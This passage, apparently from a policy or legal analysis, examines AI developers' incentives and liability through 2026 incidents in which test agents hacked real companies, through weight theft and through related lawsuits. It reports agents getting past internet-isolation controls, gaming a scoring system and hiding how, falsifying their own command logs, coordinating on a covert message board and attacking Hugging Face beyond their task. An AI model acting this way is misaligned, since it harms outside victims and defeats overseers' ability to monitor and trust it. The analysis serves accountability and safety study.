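| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | April 2026 or later | One security company | Anthropic, 30 July 2026 |
| Internal research model (Anthropic) | April 2026 or later | One company | Anthropic, 30 July 2026 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | By early August 2026 | One company | Press report, August 2026 |
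| Gemini (Google) | May 2026 | Three companies | Press report, September 2026 |

Anthropic has published the most detail. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic started looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet and found three incidents within a day. However, its automated search missed some records, and staff found a fourth incident only in August, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, including reinforcement learning records, and found nothing else as serious.

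The damage was real but limited. Opus 4.7 confused a real company with the fictional one of the same name, reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data, and deleted some records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company. The internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

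Meta's case became public through a press report. Unnamed people cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, and one said it had changed the victim's internal systems. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that Irregular had misconfigured the test and that the model had then exploited a weakness in an outside service. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts.

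Google confirmed its incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* says that one victim shared its name with the fictional target, as in the Opus 4.7 case. Google told the authorities but not the public. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) says Google argued that Gemini had stopped each time before doing further damage and that its safety checks had worked as intended. But The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google heard of the May hacks at the end of July, which suggests that whatever stopped the model did not alert the company.

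#### Faulty test or faulty model

The companies traced the incidents to a mistake in the test setup, and an Irregular spokesperson said the same problem had affected several developers. At first, Anthropic thought the mistake was most of the explanation. It had told the models they had no internet access, so they understandably treated real computers as part of the exercise.

By September, Anthropic had revised its first conclusion and decided that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that should have stopped them. This is less flattering than the first conclusion, which makes it more credible. Anthropic's researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model still attacked them, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. They also replayed the run in which the internal research model had stopped, and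 in most replays it carried on, so it may have stopped the first time only by luck. METR has begun its own investigation, with access to Anthropic's records and staff.

Another incident makes it harder to blame the tests alone. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

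Anthropic's normal pre-release checks had not shown that a model might behave this badly. Anthropic later built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of simulated runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. Anthropic was unsure how well the simulation predicted real behaviour.

#### Who noticed, and what it cost

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations described in its July account before publishing it, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A company that doesn't know it has been hacked cannot complain, cancel a contract or sue. These victims would have been good candidates for a negligence claim, since they were identifiable outsiders with real losses, but they depended on the developer to tell them about the intrusion.

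The developers were also slow to notice. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said she was surprised by how long detection took and by the lack of live monitoring. Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of its test records, after the tests.

Anthropic had less to lose from these tests than from other uses of its models. The tests ran on separate computers with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data, so a model that escaped endangered other people's property before Anthropic's. Anthropic says such tests had looked low-risk because everything inside them was fictional. That may well be true, but a company that guarded first against its own losses would have left the same gap.

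The incidents had consequences once they became public. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier reinforcement learning. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that trust in frontier models had eroded and that business customers were giving security more weight when they chose suppliers. He was predicting lost business, though, and had no sales figures. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote a letter calling for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations.

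These reactions fit the earlier account of market pressure, in which a disclosure can make up for the lack of a product. They also show a problem with relying on voluntary disclosure, since a company can delay or avoid criticism by staying silent. Anthropic searched its own records, published what it found and was criticized in July. Google said nothing publicly and was not criticized until September, and might never have been if a newspaper had not found out.

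### How a flaw could reach the next model

When a company uses a model for AI research, the model helps make its successor. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of the products a company sells, because it shapes what those products will be and how soon they arrive. A flaw in the model could also pass to its successor through the successor's code, training data or safety tests.

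If an internal model writes part of the software that trains its successor, a mistake in that code may change what the successor learns without causing any visible failure. Anthropic's accidental training on written reasoning was an error of this type. While tracing it to several misconfigurations, the company found other problems that had built up in messy code. It did not say that a model had written any of the faulty code, and people make such mistakes too.

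An AI model can introduce faults in much larger numbers than human engineers can. Suppose an internal model writes 10,000 changes to a company's training software, and ten of them contain a subtle fault that weakens the safety training of the model's successor. If human reviewers catch nine of the ten, one gets through. If the model writes eight times as much code, with 80 faults, and the reviewers are just as thorough, eight get through. If the reviewers are overwhelmed and catch only half of the 80, 40 get through.

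An internal model may also pass bad habits to its successor through training data. It may write practice problems for the successor or decide which of the successor's answers deserve a high score. If the model tends to excuse rule-breaking when a task is difficult, it may write examples containing those excuses or reward answers that use them. The successor could learn the habit from thousands of these examples, even if each one looks reasonable to a human reader.

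The flaw could also affect the tests meant to catch it. Developers have far too many records for people to read, so they use models to look for misbehaviour by other models. In Anthropic's large search, Claude inspected the 9.2 million records that had been picked out for a closer look. A model that makes excuses for reckless behaviour may accept the same excuses from the model it is checking. Anthropic has no evidence that this happened, but one of its new monitoring systems missed the Mythos 5 incident when the company tried it on the old records, although other monitors would have caught it.

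All of these could be honest errors. Stix and colleagues worry more about a scheming model, which secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A company might unknowingly use such a model for AI research, or even in place of safety researchers, and the model could gain access to more and more of the company's resources. In its own incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Scheming of this kind is a projected risk, and a flaw can be passed on without it.

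Ordinary oversight doesn't handle either possibility well. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model may be able to call on other models, change the code they depend on and start training runs. Someone who checks one model's answers, or audits the company once a year, sees only part of what the models can do together.

#### Why nobody could trace the harm

A customer harmed by a flawed AI model can identify the product and its seller, and may be able to sue without knowing anything about the older model the company used to develop it. Blaming the company's use of the older model would be far harder, because the customer would have to find the fault among the code, data and tests of both models. The company might therefore pay for the newer model's failure without learning which of its earlier practices caused it.

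Anthropic examined its production models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series to find out why Mythos 5 had explained away the evidence in front of it. Despite having all the records and the people who made them, it could not find a single root cause. An outside expert trying to find the cause from documents the company had handed over would have an even harder task.

A developer's own stake in its research models produces some caution. In April 2026, months before the test incidents became public, Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. The reasons it gave included its heavy use of internal agents and the likelihood that well-equipped attackers would want Mythos. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. This was a considerable expense for a company under pressure to sell,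 and Anthropic took it on without being sued. But the engineers were mainly protecting Anthropic's systems, its customers' data and its weights, and losing any of these would have seriously harmed Anthropic itself.

### How much of the research models now do

The more research a model does, the more chances a flaw has to spread. The available figures come from the companies themselves. Kwon and Casper, writing in January 2026, cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI generated about 90 percent of the company's internal code and that Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later reported that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, though the two figures may measure different things.

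They also fall short of what Amodei predicted. According to Stix and colleagues, he said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Fourteen months later, his company still reported a share somewhat below that.

OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal. By its own measurements, its system could complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. The trade publication Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

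AI writing a large share of the code is poor evidence that research as a whole has sped up by a similar amount, because someone still has to choose the experiments, interpret the results and check the work. Checking can become the bottleneck. Anthropic was making training environments faster than ever, then had to stop changing them for a month because its reviewers could not keep up.

This slows the self-reinforcing progress that worries Apollo Research, but it doesn't make internal use safer. If models can produce work faster than people can review it, a company in a race must either wait for the reviewers or accept work that nobody has properly examined.

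### Can an unconnected model harm anyone?

A sceptic could accept most of this and still object that a model harms nobody until someone connects it to the outside world. A file of weights does nothing on its own, and a model in a sealed test can attack only fictional companies. On this view, a developer can safely train any model as long as it controls what the model is connected to.

Anthropic's account partly supports the sceptic. The company believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Isolating tests properly is fairly ordinary engineering, and Anthropic now requires testers to verify the isolation before each test begins.

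But a model can be connected to other systems long before release. Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests that it regularly runs before releasing a model, and neither the company nor its contractor knew the model was connected. Developers also connect models deliberately, because an internal agent is of little use without access to the company's code and computers, and some tests need the internet to be realistic. Training alone rarely hurts anyone directly, as the objection holds, but that doesn't make the period before release safe.

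Isolating a model from the internet also does not prevent it from passing a flaw to its successor, which can cause harm later when the company connects the successor to other systems for use. Nor does isolation help if someone steals the weights, because the thief decides what to connect them to.

The incidents are weaker evidence for broader fears. The developers had told these models to hack something and had removed the usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. A model that attacks the wrong company during a hacking exercise may still behave well when an engineer asks it to tidy up code. None of Anthropic's models tried to copy itself out of the company, which was one of METR's main worries in 2025.

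The number of developers involved can also overstate the number of independent failures. After the first two disclosures, from OpenAI and Anthropic, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two cases did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. Meta and Google have since disclosed two more. But the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved the same contractor and much the same mistake. They show that three of the world's richest AI developers relied on one firm's settings and failed to check them adequately.

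Serious misbehaviour was also rare. Anthropic's first review found it in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate probably understates the danger of an open connection, because the review covered every run in which a model might have had internet access, including any where it had none. Even a low rate leads to incidents when a company runs hundreds of thousands of tests.

So far, the known harm to outsiders from these tests is stolen login details, exposed data, and altered or deleted records. The victims are businesses that a rich developer could easily compensate once it told them what had happened. Critics worry most about harms that would be much larger and much harder to trace, such as a weapons maker getting hold of a stolen model, or a safety flaw being passed down through several generations of models. The evidence for these harms is still limited to scenarios, simulations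 and problems that companies caught in time.

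## Theft of model weights

The critics' first premise, that market pressure needs a product outsiders can observe, is hardest to defend in the case of theft. Model weights are valuable to a developer even before it has customers, so it has a commercial reason to guard them. But a theft may harm the public far more than it harms the developer.

### What a thief gains

Weights contain the results of all the computing, data and research that went into a model. A study of weight security by the research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs. To use a stolen model, the thief needs computers and the model's architecture (the design that the weights fit into). The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a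 cent for about 750 words.

A developer also cannot monitor how a thief uses the model, as it can with its customers. Ramakrishnan points out that anyone with the weights and modest technical skill can remove a model's safeguards with a little further training.

The loss of stolen model weights is permanent because weights are a file that can be copied. A developer that recovers the file can't know how many copies the thief made, and it can't switch any of them off.

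A thief can steal and use a model's weights before the developer releases it, because the file exists as soon as the developer saves the first snapshot. The thief may prefer an unreleased model because it is more capable than anything on sale. If the thief finds a helpful-only version, there are no safeguards to remove.

In one respect, a model is easier to protect before release. RAND notes that a commercial model usually has to be available online at all times, which makes it hard to isolate. A developer could keep an unreleased model on a closed network without affecting customers, but this would inconvenience its own researchers, whose work is often the reason for keeping the model in-house.

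Theft differs from distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. RAND counts distillation among the risks to weights, but it requires a great many answers, which are much easier to collect after release. The developer can limit how many questions each customer asks and cut off suspicious accounts. Unlike a thief, who has the original model, the rival still has to pay for training and may end up with a worse one.

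### The developer's loss and the public's loss

A developer whose model weights are stolen still has its own copy and can go on using and selling the model. It loses its lead over competitors, and with it some of the profit that was supposed to repay the cost of development. The public suffers whatever harm the thief does with the model.

These losses depend on who steals the weights. A rival company that used them to catch up could cost the developer billions of dollars and harm nobody else. A terrorist group that used them to make a weapon might kill thousands of people without taking any of the developer's customers. Commercial self-interest therefore gives a developer more reason to worry about the rival. RAND draws a similar distinction between protecting intellectual property and protecting national security, and warns that one security team's peculiar view of the risks could have consequences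 far beyond its company.

The two losses can also change at different rates. A model loses much of its commercial value when a better one replaces it, but it keeps any ability it had to help someone make a weapon. A model that its developer has decided is too dangerous to sell may earn nothing, even though it could be the one the public most needs protected.

In a hypothetical example, a theft would cost a developer $2 billion in lost profit and cause $30 billion in harm to other people. The table calculates expected costs the same way as the earlier table on precautions, using a loss of $2 billion for the developer and $32 billion for society.

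| Spending on security | Chance of theft | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $400 million | $6,400 million |
| $50 million | 10% | $250 million | $3,250 million |
| $150 million | 6% | $270 million | $2,070 million |
| $400 million | 2% | $440 million | $1,040 million |
| $1,000 million | 1% | $1,020 million | $1,320 million |

The developer has some incentive to protect its weights, since it does best by spending $50 million, which halves the risk. But society would do best if the developer spent $400 million. The extra $350 million would save the developer only $160 million in expected losses, while sparing other people $2.4 billion in expected harm.

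The developer would choose to spend $400 million if a theft cost it more than $6.25 billion. For its cost to reach that level, it would have to expect to pay at least $4.25 billion of the public's $30 billion loss, or about 14 percent. Liability could correct the incentive here even if victims recovered only a fraction of their losses.

Some developers may already have that much to lose. If investors value Anthropic at $1 trillion, a theft that reduced its value by 1 percent would cost its shareholders $10 billion. Anthropic's transfer of engineers to security work in April 2026 also suggests the private incentive is real. Whether it is large enough depends on how much harm a thief could do and how much the best security costs, and both may be far greater than in the example.

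### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's study gives developers and governments a common way to describe how secure a model is. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including national security officials, security specialists and senior staff at frontier developers, and drew on records of real attacks. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Irregular's summary of the study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, describes a range from opportunistic criminals looking for money to highly resourced state operations.

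Each of the five security levels matches a class of attacker. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, explains three of them. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs. At level 3, it can also resist criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 5 is for a developer that a state has made a priority target. Levels 2 and 4 fall between these, and RAND stresses that the classes mark points on a continuous scale.

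A developer needs some margin even against attackers it can usually stop. RAND scores how feasible a single attack is and notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one theft.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable states. It thought developing the necessary defences might take five years, and doubted that anyone would do so without being asked. The experts it consulted agreed much more about weaker attackers than about powerful ones, whose methods are mostly secret, so its conclusions about defending against powerful attackers are less certain.

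RAND said that whether a model needs level 5 depends on what the model can do and whether people can get similar abilities elsewhere. It also listed urgent measures, most of which developers had not yet fully adopted but could complete in about a year. These included giving fewer people access to the weights and keeping them on a few closely monitored systems.

### How secure developers are now

Frontier developers don't publicly state which level they have reached, according to the speaker in *Security*, so the available figures are outsiders' estimates. The speaker thought that most had roughly completed level 2 and were approaching level 3, and that the most advanced might have begun some level 4 work. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts frontier developers at roughly level 3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated post on the Effective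 Altruism Forum, puts them at level 2 or 3.

The estimates are similar, but they may not be independent, and none comes from a published inspection. If they are right, developers can stop many criminals and some dishonest employees but not a determined state. Commercial self-interest might be expected to produce roughly this level of security. The Forum post says that level 5 would require so much investment that it conflicts with companies' incentives, and concludes that governments will probably have to help.

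The August 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 of the company policies it compared included commitments to protect model weights, while only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Companies that make these commitments may still postpone the hardest and most expensive security measures.

Protecting weights can also slow development. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes security teams at AI companies that want better protection but try to avoid such delays. It also reports that the SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes and trying to turn level 5 into a standard that companies could adopt. Even if the engineering succeeds, a developer in a race would still have to accept any delays the standard caused.

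### Known leaks and break-ins

RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the Mistral leak.

Both cases are known because the models became public. A spy agency that stole a model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret, and the developer might never notice it. The number of known cases is therefore weak evidence of how many thefts there have been.

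In other incidents, unauthorised people reportedly gained access to AI companies' systems or models but are not publicly known to have taken weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic began its limited release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor.

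The people who gained access to Mythos Preview could use the model, but there is no report that they copied its weights. Anthropic could end their access, whereas it could not have stopped them from using stolen weights. The case is still a warning about security before general release, because Anthropic had restricted the model to a few partners to control who used it.

### The duty to guard anthrax

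A developer has a stronger reason to prevent the theft of its model weights if it expects to be held liable for the thief's crimes. The closest precedent for such liability is the Florida anthrax case that Ramakrishnan cites.

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax to media offices and two US senators. Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, inhaled it and died. His widow, Maureen, sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute, alleging that the anthrax came from them and that they had guarded it carelessly. According to her complaint, samples had been missing from the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, as early as 1992, and Battelle had not checked the backgrounds of people it hired to work with anthrax.

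The defendants replied that they owed no duty to a stranger and could not control an unknown criminal. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court handling the case, asked Florida's Supreme Court whether state law recognised such a duty. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Justice Anstead wrote for a 4–1 majority that a laboratory handling ultrahazardous materials owes the general public a duty to take reasonable care to keep them from thieves.

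Anstead's main reason was that the laboratories had chosen to work with anthrax. Courts are reluctant to punish people who merely fail to protect a stranger, but someone who creates a danger has to manage it. The court applied an earlier Florida rule that "as the risk grows greater, so does the duty". It also considered that the public can do almost nothing to protect itself once anthrax has escaped.

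Justice Wells, who dissented, would have applied strict liability for ultrahazardous activities, which does not require proof of carelessness. But he thought a duty to the whole public went too far, and would have protected only people whom the laboratory should have recognised as likely to be harmed. That limit would have excluded many of the victims.

The court assumed for the sake of argument that Mrs Stevens's allegations were true. It decided only that her case could proceed, and said she might still fail to prove that the defendants' carelessness had caused the death.

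She never had to prove it against the government. Wiser, Gordon and Engelberg (2011), in *Government Settles Anthrax Suit for $2.5 million*, report that the government settled after eight years without admitting fault, shortly before a judge was to decide whether the suit should go to trial. Her lawyers had to return the protected documents, so the public never saw many details of the laboratory's work. Anthrax had sickened 22 people, and no other victim's suit had got as far.

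### How far the anthrax case applies to weights

The court's reasoning fits a careless AI developer in several ways. A developer chooses to create and store its weights, just as the laboratories chose to keep anthrax. If a model could help someone kill many people, theft is an obvious danger, and the potential victims can't protect the developer's computers.

The developer could object that everyone knows anthrax kills, whereas even the developer may be uncertain about a new model's most dangerous abilities. A court might not call an ordinary coding model ultrahazardous, although the developer's own test results could change the court's mind. Courts outside Florida also don't have to follow the decision.

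Victims would have a harder case against the developer if the thief were a state. If RAND is right that nobody can yet keep the most capable states away from a model connected to the internet, a developer could lose its weights without having been careless. Victims might answer that the developer should have kept such a model offline or not trained it, but judges may hesitate to require that. Victims would have a better claim if the state had exploited a weakness that an ordinary criminal could also have used. RAND's list of urgent measures would then help them, because experts considered those precautions practical in 2024.

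Delay could also weaken the victims' case by giving other companies time to post equally capable models online. If a thief used a stolen model in an attack two years after the theft, the developer could argue that the attacker would have done the same harm with one of those models, so its poor security made no difference. Stolen anthrax differs in this respect, because progress at rival laboratories doesn't make anthrax easier to obtain.

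It would also be much harder to prove where the harm came from. Wiser and colleagues explain that genetic tests linked the anthrax in the letters to a flask at Fort Detrick. But as many as 219 people had access to spores from that flask, and the FBI had only circumstantial evidence against Bruce Ivins, the researcher it blamed. Government lawyers first told the court that he lacked the equipment to make the powder, then withdrew the claim.

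A cyberattack planned with a stolen model might contain nothing comparable to those genetic markers. Investigators who seized the attacker's computers could compare the weights with the developer's, though this would be harder if the thief had retrained the model. If they found only the damage, they would have no weights to compare. The developer might know about the theft long before anyone was hurt, but would have little commercial reason to tell people who might later sue it.

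## The 2026 Hugging Face breach as a test of the argument

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and only a few of its staff used. The model had no customers who could leave, and Hugging Face had never bought access to it. If the critics are right, markets and courts should have had little influence on how OpenAI used it.

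The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google happened because someone had left a test connected to the internet. OpenAI had built controls to keep its agents offline, but the agents got past them.

Most of what the public knows comes from two reports that appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found when OpenAI let them examine the agents' records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

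### Two months of warnings

The behaviour started during reinforcement learning. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online through one of its few tools, an internal server that supplied software packages. It failed, but left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent with a similar problem left a note there asking for a file it needed. Other agents found these notes and added their own, using the server as an unofficial message board.

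By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through the server. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access, but the company kept using the server.

In late June, agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents carried on until the server broke down under their traffic on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered the takeover, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

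OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

These weeks would matter in a negligence case. OpenAI could argue that in July the agents used a different, previously unknown flaw, so fixing the old ones more thoroughly would not have stopped them. But OpenAI could also have kept the tests switched off until someone understood what the agents had been doing, which would have had little downside beyond delaying some research.

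### From cheating on a test to attacking a company

ExploitGym is another capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting a known software flaw. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it puts on its products, as is usual in such tests. From 8 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited. Wijk and colleagues found that agents given these tasks usually began looking for a way to cheat, and in doing so found the package server and each other. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some ran experiments that produced information for the group but could have made them fail their own tasks.

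Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the hidden data for any task. They expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained it, so they did not just submit it. Hundreds of them tried to learn how the scoring worked and to disguise what they had done. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

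On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials, which were already exposed on the internet, and shared them on the message board. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's computers. In less than 13 hours they went from one machine to administrator access across several of the company's systems. Around 700 agents took part, and their written reasoning shows that they joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their task.

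Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring. Either way, this was reward hacking, and it harmed an outside company.

The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, led the attack. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, joined in while running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. This supports Apollo Research's prediction that a developer would protect its customer-facing systems better than its internal ones. Even if the test required turning those safeguards off, OpenAI could have added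 a monitor to stop the test when an agent left the test environment.

### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports a talk by Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, who said the security team saw a large number of simultaneous break-in attempts and soon realised this was no ordinary human attacker. The team tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial models, but the models' safety restrictions hindered the work, and the team had to switch to an open model.

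Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether any of OpenAI's data was affected.

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack almost by accident. On 19 July, agents in later tests set off an alarm by breaking into OpenAI's research systems, partly with keys that earlier agents had left behind. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

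The alarm that started OpenAI's response was therefore about damage to OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier without setting off an alarm. One would expect this of a company that watches most closely for its own losses.

Hugging Face might have identified the culprit without help, because it had found the name of OpenAI's package server during its own investigation. It was in a much better position to do so than the two organisations that Anthropic had to tell about the intrusions into their systems.

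### How far outsiders could check the account

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they read almost nothing from before 7 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say nothing it removed was important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

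The investigators stand by their findings, but admit that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting this kind of investigation and that this affected some of their drafting choices. They had about 1,300 very long records and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not investigate how OpenAI had handled the incident. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of much of what happened in May and June and of how its staff responded.

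The agents also tampered with some of the evidence. In roughly 7 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it ran. All the cases they saw were small. Still, a plaintiff who has to rely on a developer's records may find that the model has falsified them, even if the developer honestly hands over everything.

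### A victim that did not sue

Hugging Face looked like an ideal plaintiff because it was an identifiable outsider, it knew who had attacked it, and OpenAI had admitted what happened. TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, nevertheless chose not to sue. Instead, according to the article, he asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the agents had done and to provide $100 million in computing power, rather than cash, for researchers to build better defences.

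The request is weak evidence of the size of Hugging Face's loss, since the computing power would also go to other researchers. The loss may have been fairly small. IBTimes UK reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests, and Wolf said that they had stolen no critical data. According to OpenAI's report, the agents also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems.

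The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* argues that what OpenAI owed depended on the cause. If the agents had escaped on their own, the whole field had a new problem and needed new tools, but if an engineer had set up the test badly, OpenAI owed an apology for its mistake. The second explanation would be worse for OpenAI in a negligence suit, because courts look for missing precautions and a badly configured test is one. The first explanation suited Delangue better because he was asking for a contribution to the industry's defences.

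Hugging Face also had business reasons to stay on good terms with other AI companies. OpenAI was a customer. A day after Delangue made his requests, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance to promote open models for cyber defence, with Hugging Face as a founding member. In September, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, The Next Web reported. These ties don't prove why Delangue did not sue. But tort law leaves the victim to decide whether to sue, and the companies that a developer's agents are most likely to attack may often be its suppliers, customers or partners.

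### Lawsuits by people who were not hacked

Other people went to court instead. They asked mainly for injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it.

| Date in 2026 | Who went to court | Defendants | What they want stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September | Florida, in a suit it had filed in June | OpenAI and Sam Altman | New models without guardrails approved by a third party |
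| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | OpenAI | Unauthorised access to computers, including by its agents |
| 14 October | Eight states, each in its own courts | OpenAI | Self-improving models, unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division | Further development of the most advanced models |
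| 16 November | California | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group | The alleged public nuisance and unlawful practices |

Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Coverage up to early December mentions no ruling in any of the other cases.

#### LASST's case

LASST, a small New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in what CNBC described as apparently the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm done by its rogue AI. LASST is not seeking damages, and Hugging Face is not a party to the suit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" and pointed to the steps it had already taken.

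LASST was not hacked, so it must show its own injury. It says the incident forced it to divert staff and money from other work. If the court accepts this, many organisations that monitor AI companies could sue over incidents in which they were not the victims. If the court rejects it, LASST's case may fail without a ruling on whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and hacking. LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and that OpenAI's staff either knew or deliberately avoided knowing (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). There is some evidence for both claims. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task, although a court may doubt that software can know anything in the legal sense. OpenAI's staff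 had seen agents break out before, but the company's report suggests senior people had not understood what they were seeing.

California bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, so OpenAI cannot blame the agents. It can still say that no person at OpenAI knew of the attack while it was happening.

In its complaint, LASST quotes OpenAI's own account of the test. OpenAI's openness therefore helped LASST sue it, and Ramakrishnan expects this danger to discourage developers from investigating. OpenAI nevertheless published a 37-page report knowing that lawsuits were likely, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in by then, and staying silent would have been risky too.

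#### Using a product to challenge development

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June, before the breach, over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to children and other users. The case is in Highlands County (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). After the breach, he asked the same judge to restrict how OpenAI develops its models. The motion's other requests mostly concern ChatGPT itself, such as a ban on offering it to minors in Florida (National Law Review, 2026).

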